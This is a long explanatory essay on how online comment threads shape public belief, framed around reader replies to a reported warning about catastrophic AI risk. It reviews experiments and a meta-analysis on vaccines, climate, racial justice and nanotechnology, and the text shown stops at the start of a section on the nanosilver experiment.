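# How online comments affect what the public believes about catastrophic AI risk

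## What comment threads are and how they might change a reader's beliefs

A comment thread is the list of public replies below an article, post or video. News sites, Facebook, YouTube and X all have them. *Are online users influenced by what other users say?* (Chen and Xia, 2024) cites a 2016 survey in which 77.9% of internet users had read comments at some point. Most people who read comments without posting any do so at least once a week. Since the late 2000s, researchers have run experiments to test whether comments change what readers think, mostly using topics such as vaccines, food technology, election candidates and brands. The same question now arises for catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

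On September 9, 2026, the BBC reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger called the risk from current models low but worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. The technology site Slashdot summarized the report in *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Within about five minutes, a commenter replied under the heading "Nope", arguing that AI does not think the way people do. Another reply, "This is just a distraction", contrasted "the imaginary risks of skynet" (the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films) with the water and electricity that AI consumes.

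Suppose the thread grows to ten replies, eight of which dismiss the warning while two share the worry. The causal question is whether someone who reads the article and all ten replies would believe something different after reading the article alone. People who spend time in hostile threads may well doubt the risk more than other people do, but they may have doubted it before they arrived. Nobody can read the same page for the first time twice, so researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the page and compare the groups.

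Many experiments give one group supporting comments and another group opposing comments. The difference between the groups shows how much readers' beliefs depend on which comments they see. It can't show what would happen if the comments were removed, because both groups saw some. Testing that requires a third group that reads the article without comments.

### Three outcomes that can move separately

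Comments might change at least three kinds of belief. The first is about the risk itself, meaning how likely the reader thinks it is that AI kills everyone. The second is about other people's opinions, including perceived reader consensus, which is a reader's estimate of how many other readers agree with the message. The third is trust in the messenger, or credibility, which is how far people believe a source given its expertise, integrity and goodwill.

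Three imaginary readers of the Hubinger story show how these come apart. Each starts out thinking the risk is about 5%.

- Anna finishes the thread and still thinks 5%. But she would have guessed that half of all readers take the warning seriously, and now she guesses a fifth.
- Ben reads a reply which points out that Anthropic sells AI and profits from making it sound powerful. He trusts Hubinger less. His 5% stays where it was, because he got it from other sources.
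- Carla reads the "Nope" comment, finds its argument convincing and drops to 1%. She thinks no worse of Hubinger and has not given the public a thought.

A study that measured only trust would find an effect on Ben but not on Carla. Carla's case also shows that a comment can contain an argument, which may persuade readers in the same way an article does. Explaining that effect doesn't require a special theory of comments.

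Researchers sometimes confuse these outcomes. Chen and Xia say that favorable comments gave readers a more favorable opinion in an experiment from Zerback and Fawzi's *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?* (2016). But Zerback and Fawzi asked people for their own opinions before showing them any comments. The difference afterwards was in people's estimates of what the public thought.

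### Words for comments and for disagreement

Comment valence is whether comments support or oppose the message they are posted under. "We are doomed" is therefore a positive comment under Hubinger's warning but a negative one under an article that plays down the risk. Because "positive" and "negative" can be confusing here, "supporting" and "opposing" are safer labels.

Incivility is needlessly disrespectful language, such as insults and name-calling, whatever position it supports. A reply that calls the doubters morons is uncivil even though it supports the warning, while "Nope" opposes the warning without insulting anyone. Some studies report that uncivil comments change how readers judge the subject or source of an article, and researchers call this the nasty effect.

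Ridicule treats a claim, or the person who makes it, as laughable, with or without rude words. Another story on the same warning, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, comes close to ridicule without being rude. Its subheading compares the chance of extinction to a football team's chance of reaching the playoffs: "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". The news outlet made that joke, so a reader could see it before reading any comments. Counter-speech is a reply that disputes a hostile or false comment in the same thread.

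Attitude polarization occurs when groups that already disagree move further apart in their beliefs. For example, attitudes have polarized if, after reading a thread, worried readers raise their estimate of the risk from 20% to 30% and doubters lower theirs from 2% to 1%. Perceived polarization occurs when people come to think the public is more divided, whether or not it is. A nasty argument between two strangers could increase perceived polarization without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

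### How researchers measure the size of an effect

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Suppose readers of supporting comments rate the AI risk at 42 on a 100-point scale, readers of opposing comments rate it at 30, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d is 12/20, or 0.6.

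The effect size r is a correlation from -1 to 1 that shows how strongly an outcome depends on which comments people saw. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Chen and Xia's pooled figure for the effect of comment valence on beliefs and attitudes is r = .29. This is equivalent to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the supporting-comment and opposing-comment groups (d = 2r / √(1 − r²)). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the supporting-comment group scores higher than about 73% of the opposing-comment group. That is a sizable gap for a few lines of text from strangers, but the groups still overlap heavily. The type of comments accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's answers (r² ≈ .08).

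A statistically significant effect can still be very small. In 2014 Facebook researchers published an experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 people, while a typical national opinion poll has about 1,000 respondents. Pew Research Center (2014) pointed out that with a sample as large as Facebook's, even tiny differences are statistically significant.

In two experiments, comments affected what people thought of a message more than what they thought about its subject. Chen and Xia list an experiment by Walther and colleagues (2010) with comments below anti-marijuana announcements on YouTube. Whether the comments were positive or negative had an effect of r = .32 on what people thought of the announcement, but only .08 on what they thought of marijuana. In an experiment by Lu and Sun (2022) on COVID-19 vaccination, the effect was .30 for negative thoughts about the post and .03 for vaccine hesitancy.

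Used in this way, r and d cannot detect attitude polarization, because both compare group averages. If a thread makes worried readers more worried and doubters more doubtful by the same amount, the average stays the same and d is zero, even though everyone's views have changed. To detect polarization, researchers have to look at each side separately or measure how extreme the answers are.

### Five ways a thread could act on a reader

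**Comments as a quick cue to quality.** Few readers can check a forecast about machines that do not exist yet, but they can quickly see that eight out of ten commenters scoff at it. On this account, readers who lack the time or knowledge to judge the claim infer from others' rejection that something must be wrong with the article or its source, and so they discount the claim. *Comments and Credibility* (Naab, Heinbach and colleagues, 2020) found that critical comments lower the credibility readers give a news article, which supports the step from seeing others' rejection to doubting the article.

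Readers who have better information than the comments should respond less to them. Consistent with this, Chen and Xia found that whether comments were positive or negative affected ratings of news articles less than ratings of other content, and they suggest this is because people already have settled views of news outlets. The account fails to explain belief if readers lower their estimate of the risk without changing their opinion of the article or its source.

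**Comments as samples of public opinion.** Exemplification theory, which the psychologist Dolf Zillmann developed in the 1990s, holds that people generalize from a few vivid cases to a whole population. A reader who sees ten commenters reject a warning about catastrophic AI risk would conclude that most people reject it, and then shift their own view toward the apparent majority.

Zerback and Fawzi tested the early part of this. They showed 364 people in Germany a clip of a young immigrant bullying a German child. Most participants then saw either two or ten Facebook comments on whether violent immigrants should face eviction; a control group saw only the video. Two comments made almost no difference. Ten unanimous ones did:

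| What people saw | Estimated support for eviction among Germans | Estimated support among German internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Ten comments against eviction | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| Ten comments for eviction | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Video only | 59.6% | 57.5% |

The gap is wider for internet users, as the theory predicts, since the commenters resemble them more closely. The bottom row shows that only the opposing comments changed estimates, while the supporting comments added nothing to the video's effect. Without that row, the table would seem to show comments moving estimates in both directions.

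Soffer and Gordoni's *The role of user comments in estimation of the public opinion climate* found, in an experiment with 1,510 people, that readers' estimates of public opinion depend mainly on whether comments are positive or negative, and little on whether the commenter tells a personal story. The experiments in *‘Vox Twitterati’* found that tweets quoted in news articles changed readers' picture of public opinion and, indirectly, their own opinions. The indirect effect is less certain, because researchers can randomize the tweets but not what readers conclude from them. People also tend to assume that others share their views, so readers' own opinions could have shaped their estimates of public opinion instead.

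A good test would be to give readers a reliable poll result along with the thread. If hostile replies still lower belief in the risk among people who know the true figure, the effect cannot come from misjudging public opinion. The theory also implies that longer one-sided threads should shift beliefs more. In the studies Chen and Xia pooled, however, effects on belief were weaker where people read more comments, although those studies also differed in many other ways. Zerback and Fawzi expect stronger effects on new issues, where people don't yet have a sense of public opinion, and AI extinction is plausibly such an issue.

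**Pressure to conform and to stay silent.** The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the spiral of silence theory in 1974. According to the theory, people watch which opinions seem to be winning, and those who think they are in the minority keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their side look smaller, so others who share their view become even less likely to speak. For example, a reader worried about AI might see eight dismissive replies and decide not to post a disagreement. Later readers would see a thread that understates how many people are worried.

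This theory is about what people say, and people can go quiet without changing their minds. It therefore predicts a gap between what they post and how they answer in private. If anonymous answers shift as much as public ones, social pressure alone doesn't explain the shift.

There is modest evidence that people are less willing to comment when a thread opposes their view. In Zerback and Fawzi's experiment, 44.7% of people who favored eviction were willing to comment when the thread agreed with them and 21.2% when it opposed them, but this pattern was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .089). People who opposed eviction showed no such drop. Across 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) reports a correlation of r = .10 (a d of about 0.2) between perceived support and speaking out. The link was no weaker online than offline, which is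 slightly at odds with a theory about fear of isolation, since online strangers can do little to isolate anyone. The link was strongest (r = .34) when people talked to family, friends or neighbors about issues that affect their daily lives, which fits the theory better because isolation from these people would hurt.

**Defense of prior views.** Motivated reasoning is the tendency to protect what one already believes. An unwelcome comment irritates a reader, who rejects it because of that irritation, then comes up with reasons for the rejection and ends up more convinced than before. Unlike the cue and sample accounts, this account predicts that the same thread should push worried readers and doubters in opposite directions. If both groups move toward the commenters' view, motivated reasoning is wrong about that thread, and the other two accounts become more plausible.

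In Asker and Dinas's *Thinking Fast and Furious* (2019), 660 Americans read a real *USA Today* story on either gun control or a Pacific trade agreement, some with three real reader comments below it and others with none. Everyone then gave an opinion on a slider from 0 to 100, and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from the midpoint, from 0 (neutral) to 1 (either extreme). The average was .45 without comments and .51 with them, a shift of about three points away from the middle of the original slider. The reported standard error implies an effect size (d) of roughly 0.16.

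Only the more emotional comments had this effect. It was not explained by the comments' length, how informative they were, or whether the reader agreed with them. Asker and Dinas take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, and add that the effect was larger among people who knew more about politics (9.4 percentage points against 2.1). That difference of 7.3 points is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.5. Someone who moved from 30 to 70 would also get the same score before and after, so the result shows that opinions became more extreme but does not establish that people moved further toward the side they already favored. A reader with no settled view on AI extinction would also have little to defend through motivated reasoning.

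**Emotional contagion.** People may catch feelings from text much as they do from faces. Replies full of contempt or amusement would then put readers in a similar mood, and that mood would affect their judgment of how serious the danger is. The best-known evidence is a Facebook experiment in which researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in people's feeds. *Emotional Contagion*, in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and that the reverse held for people who saw fewer negative posts.

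That experiment measured the words people typed, which are weak evidence of what they felt and weaker evidence of what they believed about any risk. A direct test would keep the argument of a reply constant and vary only its emotional tone. If the calm and furious versions affected readers' moods differently but their beliefs equally, contagion would not explain the change in belief. Asker and Dinas's finding about emotional comments fits contagion almost as well as it fits motivated reasoning, because a reader who has caught someone's anger may also choose a more extreme position on a slider.

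### What experiments, observation and surveys can show

Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause because they are the only one of the three methods in which researchers randomly assign who sees which comments. But the conditions are artificial. Participants know they are in a study, and Zerback and Fawzi concede that theirs probably paid more attention to the comments than they would on an ordinary day. Experiments also show the thread to people who would normally never scroll down to it. Researchers take most measurements within minutes, and Asker and Dinas did not test whether their effect lasted.

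Studies of real threads show what people do outside an experiment, often on a very large scale. But people choose what they read, and friends resemble each other, which makes influence hard to isolate. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) compared the emotions that a random sample of Twitter users saw and expressed over a week with a statistical model of what would happen without contagion. The model accounts for some confounding factors but not all. Natural events occasionally provide something close to an experiment. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain in one city changed the emotional content of Facebook posts there, and then of posts by friends in other cities where it was dry. Because people's moods don't cause rain, the influence must have started in the rainy city. Nothing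 comparably random determines who reads the replies to a warning about AI.

Surveys can measure how many people take catastrophic AI risk seriously, how many read comments, and how accurately people estimate public opinion. But if regular comment readers are more doubtful about the risk than other people, a single survey cannot show whether reading comments made them doubtful or whether people who already had doubts were drawn to the comments.

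## Experiments with agreeing and disagreeing comments on vaccines and climate change

Most experiments on comment valence cover one topic and a few hundred people at most, so researchers learn more by pooling them. Chen and Xia searched 12 databases in December 2021 and August 2022 for English-language articles, conference papers and theses about online comments. They found 4,729 items, removed 1,078 duplicates and screened the rest. A work qualified if it reported at least one experiment that compared supporting with opposing comments and measured any of five outcomes. The pooled results cover 48 studies, some of which measured several outcomes:

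| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Pooled r | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the message | 10 | 2,179 | .22 | 54% |
| Beliefs and attitudes about the issue | 31 | 7,438 | .29 | 93% |
| Behavior and intentions | 13 | 4,896 | .09 | 63% |
| Speaking out in line with the comments | 5 | 2,883 | .26 | 80% |
| Emotions | 4 | 984 | .16 | 51% |

The last column, I², is the share of the variation in the studies' results that sampling chance does not explain. It would be near zero if all 31 belief studies were measuring the same effect. It is 93%, so they are measuring very different effects, and the average of .29 depends heavily on which topics researchers chose.

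Missing data could also distort the figures. Chen and Xia identified 47 studies that measured beliefs or attitudes, but only 31 reported enough data to calculate an effect. A statistical test for publication bias (journals publishing positive results and leaving out null ones) found signs of it for speaking out and emotions but not for beliefs, so the averages for speaking out and emotions may be too high.

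### Large effects for brands, small ones for vaccines

The effects in the 31 belief studies range from −.09 to .72. The table below lists the four largest first, then all ten studies about a health choice or the risks of a technology.

| What people judged | Participants | r |
|---|---|---|
| A brand | 70 | .72 |
| A health brand | 206 | .68 |
| A Facebook relationship status | 453 | .64 |
| A political candidate's trustworthiness | 520 | .62 |
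| Home birth | 1,128 | .41 |
| Genetically modified food (second study) | 146 | .34 |
| Genetically modified food (first study) | 140 | .21 |
| Food made with nanotechnology | 209 | .18 |
| Smoking | 404 | .11 |
| Marijuana | 152 | .08 |
| Flu vaccine | 271 | .07 |
| Organic food | 124 | .06 |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 465 | .03 |
| E-cigarettes | 50 | −.09 |

Chen and Xia did not calculate a separate average for the ten health and technology studies, but their table contains what is needed. Multiply each study's r by its number of participants, add up the results and divide by the total number of participants:

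671.6 / 3,089 ≈ .22

Leaving out the home-birth study gives

209.1 / 1,961 ≈ .11

The average gap between readers of supporting and opposing comments is about 0.44 standard deviations with one experiment included and 0.21 without it. That experiment, which had 37% of the participants, therefore accounts for about half of the average gap.

This method is cruder than Chen and Xia's, which allows for real differences between studies. But the weighting makes little difference to the lower figure, since counting all nine remaining studies equally also gives .11. Including two experiments on the stigma of depression as health studies would lower it slightly, to .09.

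The effects for vaccines are near the bottom of the range. Chen and Xia list the two belief studies, with effects of .03 and .07, and an experiment by Peter and colleagues (2014) on intentions to get a flu shot, with an effect of .08. A plausible reason the effects are larger for brands is that people have heard about vaccines all their lives, while someone judging an unfamiliar company may have little to go on except the post and the comments.

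The home-birth experiment does not fit that explanation well. In *Follow the Crowd*, Witteman, Fagerlin and colleagues (2013) gave 1,703 Americans a news article assembled from real articles, with or without real reader comments. Participants rated their opinion of home birth from 0 (extremely negative) to 100 (extremely positive). The average rating was 63 among those who saw favorable comments and 39 among those who saw unfavorable ones. The comments affected people who said they already knew "a lot" about home birth as much as people who had known nothing.

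Witteman and colleagues also varied what kind of comments people saw. The gap between people who saw favorable comments and people who saw unfavorable ones was 27 points when the comments told personal stories and 19 points when they gave facts. Even the factual comments had a larger effect than any comments did in the vaccine studies. Self-rated knowledge may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a person can know a fair amount about home birth without having taken a side on it, which is less common with vaccines.

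The choice of comments shown with a warning about AI extinction could shift beliefs by about 0.9 standard deviations if people respond as they did to the home-birth article, or by about 0.2 if they respond as they did, on average, to the other nine topics.

### Uniform and mixed threads

Most of these experiments used threads in which every comment took the same side. Chen and Xia compared them with experiments whose threads leaned one way but included some dissent. Uniform threads had an average effect on beliefs of r = .38 (20 studies). The average for mixed threads was .14 (8 studies), with a 95% interval from −.04 to .32, so they did not reliably change beliefs. The average effect on behavior and intentions was .15 for uniform threads and .02 for mixed ones.

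A little dissent may explain the smaller effects in the mixed group, but this is a comparison between studies that also differ in topic. A reader who sees ten out of ten commenters reject a claim may conclude that everybody rejects it, while two defenders out of ten show that the question is open. However, the uniform group contains the experiments on a health brand, a relationship status and a political candidate, all with effects above .6, and the mixed group contains the two experiments on the stigma of depression, with effects near zero.

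Most of the difference disappears among studies of health and technology. Excluding home birth, the seven studies in that group with uniform threads have an average r of .11, weighted by sample size. The one study with a mixed thread, an experiment on smoking by Shi and colleagues (2014), also has an r of .11. One mixed study is very little evidence, but it suggests that topic explains a good part of the gap between .38 and .14.

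Chen and Xia describe two experiments that are better evidence because they randomly assigned people to uniform or mixed threads on the same topic. Duncan and Coppini (2019) found that unanimous comments changed opinions of a political candidate while mixed comments did not. In Kuttschreuter and Hilverda's experiment (2019) on food made with nanotechnology, people who read only favorable comments saw less risk than people who read mixed or unfavorable ones. Both results support the idea that dissent weakens a thread's influence, but they don't establish how much dissent it takes, which matters because real threads are rarely unanimous.

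### Vaccine experiments

The best-known vaccine experiment appeared to show that strangers are as persuasive as a government agency. In *Reexamining health messages in the digital age*, Kareklas, Muehling and Weber (2015) showed 129 people made-up public service announcements. According to Washington State University, where the three worked, one announcement favored vaccination and seemed to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while the other opposed it and seemed to come from a "National Vaccine Information Council". Comments from four people who either praised or criticized vaccination appeared below the announcement, according to Pharmacy Times' *Online Comments Impact Vaccine Opinions*. Participants knew nothing about the commenters.

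The comments influenced people's attitudes and their intention to vaccinate about as much as the announcements did. Ioannis Kareklas said the result "kind of blew us away", but both effects may have been small, since a single short announcement probably does little to change someone's mind about vaccines. An experiment with 129 people split into two halves can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily miss a real difference between the influence of the CDC and that of the commenters.

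In a second experiment, Kareklas and colleagues identified the commenters as an English literature student, a healthcare lobbyist, and a doctor specializing in infectious diseases and vaccinology. This time, the doctor's comments had more influence than the announcement. This differs from following a crowd, because an infectious disease specialist's disagreement with a health announcement is expert testimony, and it would be odd to ignore it. The equivalent for AI would be a reply from a well-known AI researcher, which might matter more than dozens of anonymous replies.

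The same three researchers, Weber, Muehling and Kareklas, later tested comments below vaccine memes in *How Unsponsored, Online User-Generated Content Impacts Consumer Attitudes and Intentions toward Vaccinations*. In an experiment with 129 people, those who saw anti-vaccine comments under an anti-vaccine meme were more willing to vaccinate than those who saw pro-vaccine comments. The researchers suggest this was reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing you. But the backfire did not recur in their larger experiment with 339 students, where pro-vaccine comments under an anti-vaccine meme produced the most favorable attitudes. In all three of their experiments, participants found the pro-vaccine comments more credible, so an opposing comment can also fail because readers don't believe it.

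Two other vaccine experiments found smaller effects. In Kim, Han and Seo's experiment on the flu vaccine (2020), 271 people read four Facebook comments. Chen and Xia cite it as a case in which favorable comments improved attitudes, but they calculated an effect of r = .07. With 271 people, the 95% interval runs from about −.05 to .19, so the result is compatible with no effect. Lu and Sun's experiment on COVID-19 vaccination (2022) had 465 participants and used five comments. The effect on vaccine hesitancy was r = .03, with a 95% interval from about −.06 to .12, which rules out an effect as large as the one in the home-birth study.

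Besides the large effect on what Lu and Sun's participants thought about the post, the comments had a small effect on how angry they felt (r = .10). People who saw supporting comments also expected the post to make others more willing to vaccinate.

That last result appears again in *The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication* (Lu and Tu, 2024). In September 2020, 522 Americans saw a post promoting face masks, with comments for or against wearing them. Opposing comments clearly lowered people's estimates of how much the post would influence others (a coefficient of 1.49, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 2.00). For people's own intention to wear a mask, the coefficient was 0.07, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.13. That interval is much narrower than the one for rude versus polite comments on the same outcome, so the coefficient is probably only the part of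 the difference between the two groups that the statistical model attributes to people's ideas about others. The clearest effect was on what participants thought other people would do.

### Ten comments under a climate blog post

In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) measured belief about an issue, support for a post and perceived reader consensus in the same experiment. In 2014, they recruited a sample of Americans that roughly matched the census for age, gender and region. Each person read one of two 888-word blog posts, one explaining the mainstream view that greenhouse gases are warming the planet and the other collecting common contrarian arguments against it. Below the post were ten comments from invented users, which either all accepted or all rejected mainstream climate science. All the comments were polite, so rudeness could not explain any effect.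 After ten people failed a comprehension check, 393 remained.

Participants estimated how many out of 100 readers would support the post's basic argument, and rated their own support for it from 1 to 5. They also answered five questions about climate change, which Lewandowsky and colleagues averaged into a belief score from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Post | Comments | Readers thought to support the post (of 100) | Own support for the post | Belief in human-caused warming |
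|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Supporting the post | 64.7 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Mainstream | Opposing the post | 48.1 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Contrarian | Supporting the post | 63.5 | 3.46 | 2.99 |
| Contrarian | Opposing the post | 47.8 | 3.10 | 3.19 |

Compared with people who saw supporting comments under the mainstream post, people who saw ten hostile comments thought 17 fewer readers out of 100 supported the post. Their own support for it was 0.39 points lower, and their belief in climate change was 0.01 points lower. No group read the post without comments, so the supporting comments may have caused part of these differences.

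Across both posts, the reported statistics correspond to a correlation between the type of comments and perceived reader consensus of about .34, and .16 for support for the post. The type of comments had a correlation of .04 with belief in climate change (95% interval from −.08 to .15). The post had a clearer effect on that belief (r = .18). Participants therefore seem to have used the comments to judge the post and its audience, but not to judge whether climate change is real.

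#### Careful readers

Contrarian comments did reduce belief in climate change in one case, when Lewandowsky and colleagues looked separately at the 183 people who spent between 100 seconds and 30 minutes on roughly 1,000 words of comments. The reported statistic (F = 6.58) corresponds to an r of about .19, close to the effect of the post in the full sample.

Perhaps comments can change beliefs, but only if people read them, and more than half of the participants apparently did not. Random assignment protects a comparison between all 393 people, but it doesn't fully protect one between those who kept reading, because people chose how long to read after they saw which comments they had. If readers who accept climate science tend to give up on a contrarian thread after ten seconds, those who remain will have been more skeptical from the start, and the comments will seem to have persuaded them.

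#### Did perceived consensus change beliefs?

Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that comments affected belief in climate change indirectly, by changing how many readers people thought sided with mainstream science. People who thought more readers sided with it believed more strongly in climate change themselves (r = .25). Using a statistical model that combines these two relationships, they estimate that contrarian comments under the mainstream post lowered belief by 0.13 points. They add that 13.5% of participants were exactly neutral and that a popular blog can have 1.5 million readers, so a small effect could move many people toward rejecting climate science.

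The observed drop was 0.01. The the 0.13 estimate is the drop the model predicts if perceived consensus causes belief and comments affect belief in no other way.

The second step is the weak point because, as in the experiments on quoted tweets, researchers randomly assigned the comments but not people's ideas about other readers. Someone who accepts climate science for unrelated reasons may guess that many readers accept it too.

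Some other effect of the comments could have canceled out the drop. Supporting comments might, for instance, have irritated some readers. The first version of the model allowed for such an effect. Its two relevant coefficients add up to an opposite effect of about 0.12 points under the mainstream post, which would almost cancel the indirect one. But neither coefficient was statistically significant, so Lewandowsky and colleagues removed both from the final model, and the figure of 0.13 depends on that choice.

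The observed result is also imprecise. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.23 points around the drop of 0.01, so a true drop of 0.13 remains possible. Under the contrarian post, the two groups differed by 0.20 points in the predicted direction, though this too is within the margin of error. The experiment is too small to prove that comments have no effect on climate belief, but it gives no good reason to think that they are moving large numbers of blog readers toward rejection.

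Lewandowsky and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Stavrositu and Kim (2015) showed people a blog post about skin cancer. Dismissive comments lowered readers' estimates of how many other readers intended to get screened, and people with lower estimates were less inclined to get screened themselves. The comments affected those estimates only weakly, and the link between estimates and intentions is again a correlation. Winter and Krämer (2016) used a post about the psychological harms of violent video games. Dissenting comments reduced acceptance of the evidence, but only among people with no personal stake in the topic. This is a direct effect on belief, and it fits the idea that comments matter most to readers who have not yet taken a side.

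Misinformation, like comments, changes people's perception of consensus more than their own beliefs. In the second experiment of *The gateway (mis)belief model*, people who read misinformation estimated the agreement among climate scientists at 63%, against 72% in the control group. Their belief that climate change is happening was also lower, but the misinformation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that belief, compared with 6% of the variation in perceived agreement.

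### A larger experiment from 2026

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, ran two experiments that improve on the earlier ones. They published their plans in advance, used real Facebook comments, included groups that saw no comments, and had far more participants. Their topic was racial justice in the United States, which is further from AI risk than vaccines or climate change are. But many people already hold firm views on it, which makes it a demanding test.

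In the main experiment on attitudes, 3,868 American adults read three posts in support of racial justice. Below each post were two supporting comments, two opposing comments or none. Afterwards, participants answered questions about racial issues and about Color of Change, the organization that the posts promoted. They could also pledge part of a possible $100 lottery prize to it. Compared with people who saw no comments:

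- Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the posts by 0.12 standard deviations. Supporting comments had no detectable effect (0.03, in the same direction).
- Opposing comments lowered the share of people who pledged money from 73% to 68%. The difference is again about 0.12 standard deviations.
- Neither kind of comment changed how many people signed up for the organization's newsletter.

The gap between the supporting and opposing groups was 0.09 standard deviations, or an r of about .04. This is far below Chen and Xia's average of .29 but very close to the effects in the vaccine studies. The effect may be small partly because each post had only two comments, and most comments stated a position without giving reasons. Still, two short comments per post were enough to lose the organization some donations.

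The attitude score combines several measures, including opinions of the organization, opinions of Black Americans and how important people thought the issues were. The clearest changes were in how favorably people saw the organization and how important they considered fairness in education. The overall figure of 0.12 therefore combines a loss of trust in the messenger with a change of view about the issue, which are two of the three outcomes in the previous section.

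#### Opposing comments matter more than supporting ones

This asymmetry matches the result of Zerback and Fawzi's experiment on immigration, where only opposing comments changed people's estimates of public opinion. Most studies in Chen and Xia's analysis could not detect such an asymmetry, because they compared supporting comments directly with opposing ones.

Donati and Song explain it with a simple model of attention. The change in a reader's attitude is

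μ = w × x

where w is the share of attention that goes to the comments rather than the post, and x is the distance between the comments' position and the post's. Opposing comments have an x of −1, so the more attention they attract, the further they pull the reader away. Supporting comments repeat what the post already argues. Their x is 0, and no amount of attention can make them matter. This last part is an assumption of the model, not something it discovers. If supporting comments brought new arguments or made a view seem more popular than readers expected, they could have an effect too.

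The model also predicts that people pay more attention to comments that surprise them. In the group without comments, 48% of participants expected progressives to be more likely to comment, and 17% expected conservatives to be. Critical comments under a progressive post were therefore unexpected for many readers. The model implies that another mocking reply will attract less attention from someone who already expects mockery under every warning about AI.

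#### What the results imply about the explanations

Pledges to the organization fell among both Democrats (by 6.4%) and Republicans (by 12.6%) who saw hostile comments, and Donati and Song found little evidence that attitudes shifted differently across groups. These results contradict the prediction from motivated reasoning that hostile comments should push supporters and skeptics in opposite directions.

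Compared with supporting comments, opposing comments raised anger and annoyance by more than a standard deviation among Democrats, while Republicans became somewhat less annoyed. Both parties still changed their behavior in the same direction, which suggests that anger is not the main reason comments change minds.

Perceived public opinion explains only part of the result. Donati and Song paid participants for accurate guesses about how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about race. Among Democrats, opposing comments made progressive views seem less common. The change was smaller and not statistically significant among Republicans, and there was none among independents. Since people in both parties pledged less money, the comments probably did more than change what participants thought others believed. This is another reason to doubt Lewandowsky and colleagues'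 proposal that comments affect beliefs mainly by changing perceived consensus.

#### What Facebook users did

In spring 2025, Donati and Song also ran the posts as Facebook ads that reached about 1,054,000 users. They randomly divided users into four groups, which saw the ads with no comments, two supporting comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Software immediately hid any new comments, so the threads stayed as designed.

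Facebook showed the comments only to users who clicked to expand the ad, and only 0.29% did. Survey experiments show the comments to every participant. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations on people who see a thread would therefore be much smaller when averaged over an ad's full audience. Ads are an extreme case, though, because few people care to explore them. In the survey experiment, 86% of participants said they read comments on social media at least sometimes.

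Ads with opposing comments also received about 43% more reactions, comments and shares than ads without comments, and 15% more clicks on the link to the organization's website. Most of the additional reactions and comments supported the post. So opposing comments can bring an organization more visitors while making readers less willing to give it money. Ads with one comment of each kind had no clear effect on engagement or link clicks, which gives some further support to the idea that dissent weakens a thread's influence. However, this part of the research measured clicks rather than beliefs.

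### How long the effects last

Donati and Song showed people the posts once and did not contact them again, which is typical of these experiments. The studies so far therefore cannot show whether an effect lasts for months or disappears by the next morning, even though a small lasting effect could be more important than a large brief one.

The best experiment of this kind concerns political propaganda. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) tested astroturfing comments, which create a false impression of public support for an opinion. They showed pro-Russian comments to 2,353 people and measured the short- and long-term effects on three issues. The comments changed people's opinions and made people less certain.

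Their clearest finding about duration is that inoculation, a warning that prepares people for persuasion, protected readers from the comments only for a short time. Some participants received one of three kinds of inoculation before the experiment, and only the kind that refuted the specific arguments they were about to read worked. Zerback and Töpfl's companion article, *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, reports the same pattern for readers' picture of public opinion. A few fake comments were enough to distort it, and inoculation helped only briefly.

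Research on stereotypes also provides indirect evidence. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an experiment by Stangor, Sechrist and Jost (2001) in which people learned what their peers thought of a minority group and then shifted their own attitudes toward those of their peers. The change was still detectable later in a different setting. But those participants received explicit information about people like themselves, which is stronger than ten comments from strangers.

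Repetition could matter more than the duration of any single effect. Chen and Xia suggest that small effects may grow in people who read similar comments every day. That is plausible, but the effects could also shrink if people stop noticing comments they have seen many times. To test this, researchers would need to control what participants see over several weeks and then measure their beliefs some time after the last comment.

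## Rude comments and polarized views of risky technologies

All the comments in Lewandowsky and colleagues' climate experiment were polite, so it could not show whether insults have effects that polite disagreement does not. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The “Nasty Effect”*, using comments about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at very small scales. They kept the opinions in the thread the same and changed only how rudely people expressed them. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Incorporating Science Communication Research into the University Classroom* (2014), their result affected decisions about comment policy at news organizations such as *Popular Science*.

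### The nanosilver experiment

Participants read a blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill bacteria but can contaminate water. The researchers worked with a science writer to produce a balanced post, according to the public radio station WFDD. In the comments below it, some people welcomed the technology and others worried about it.

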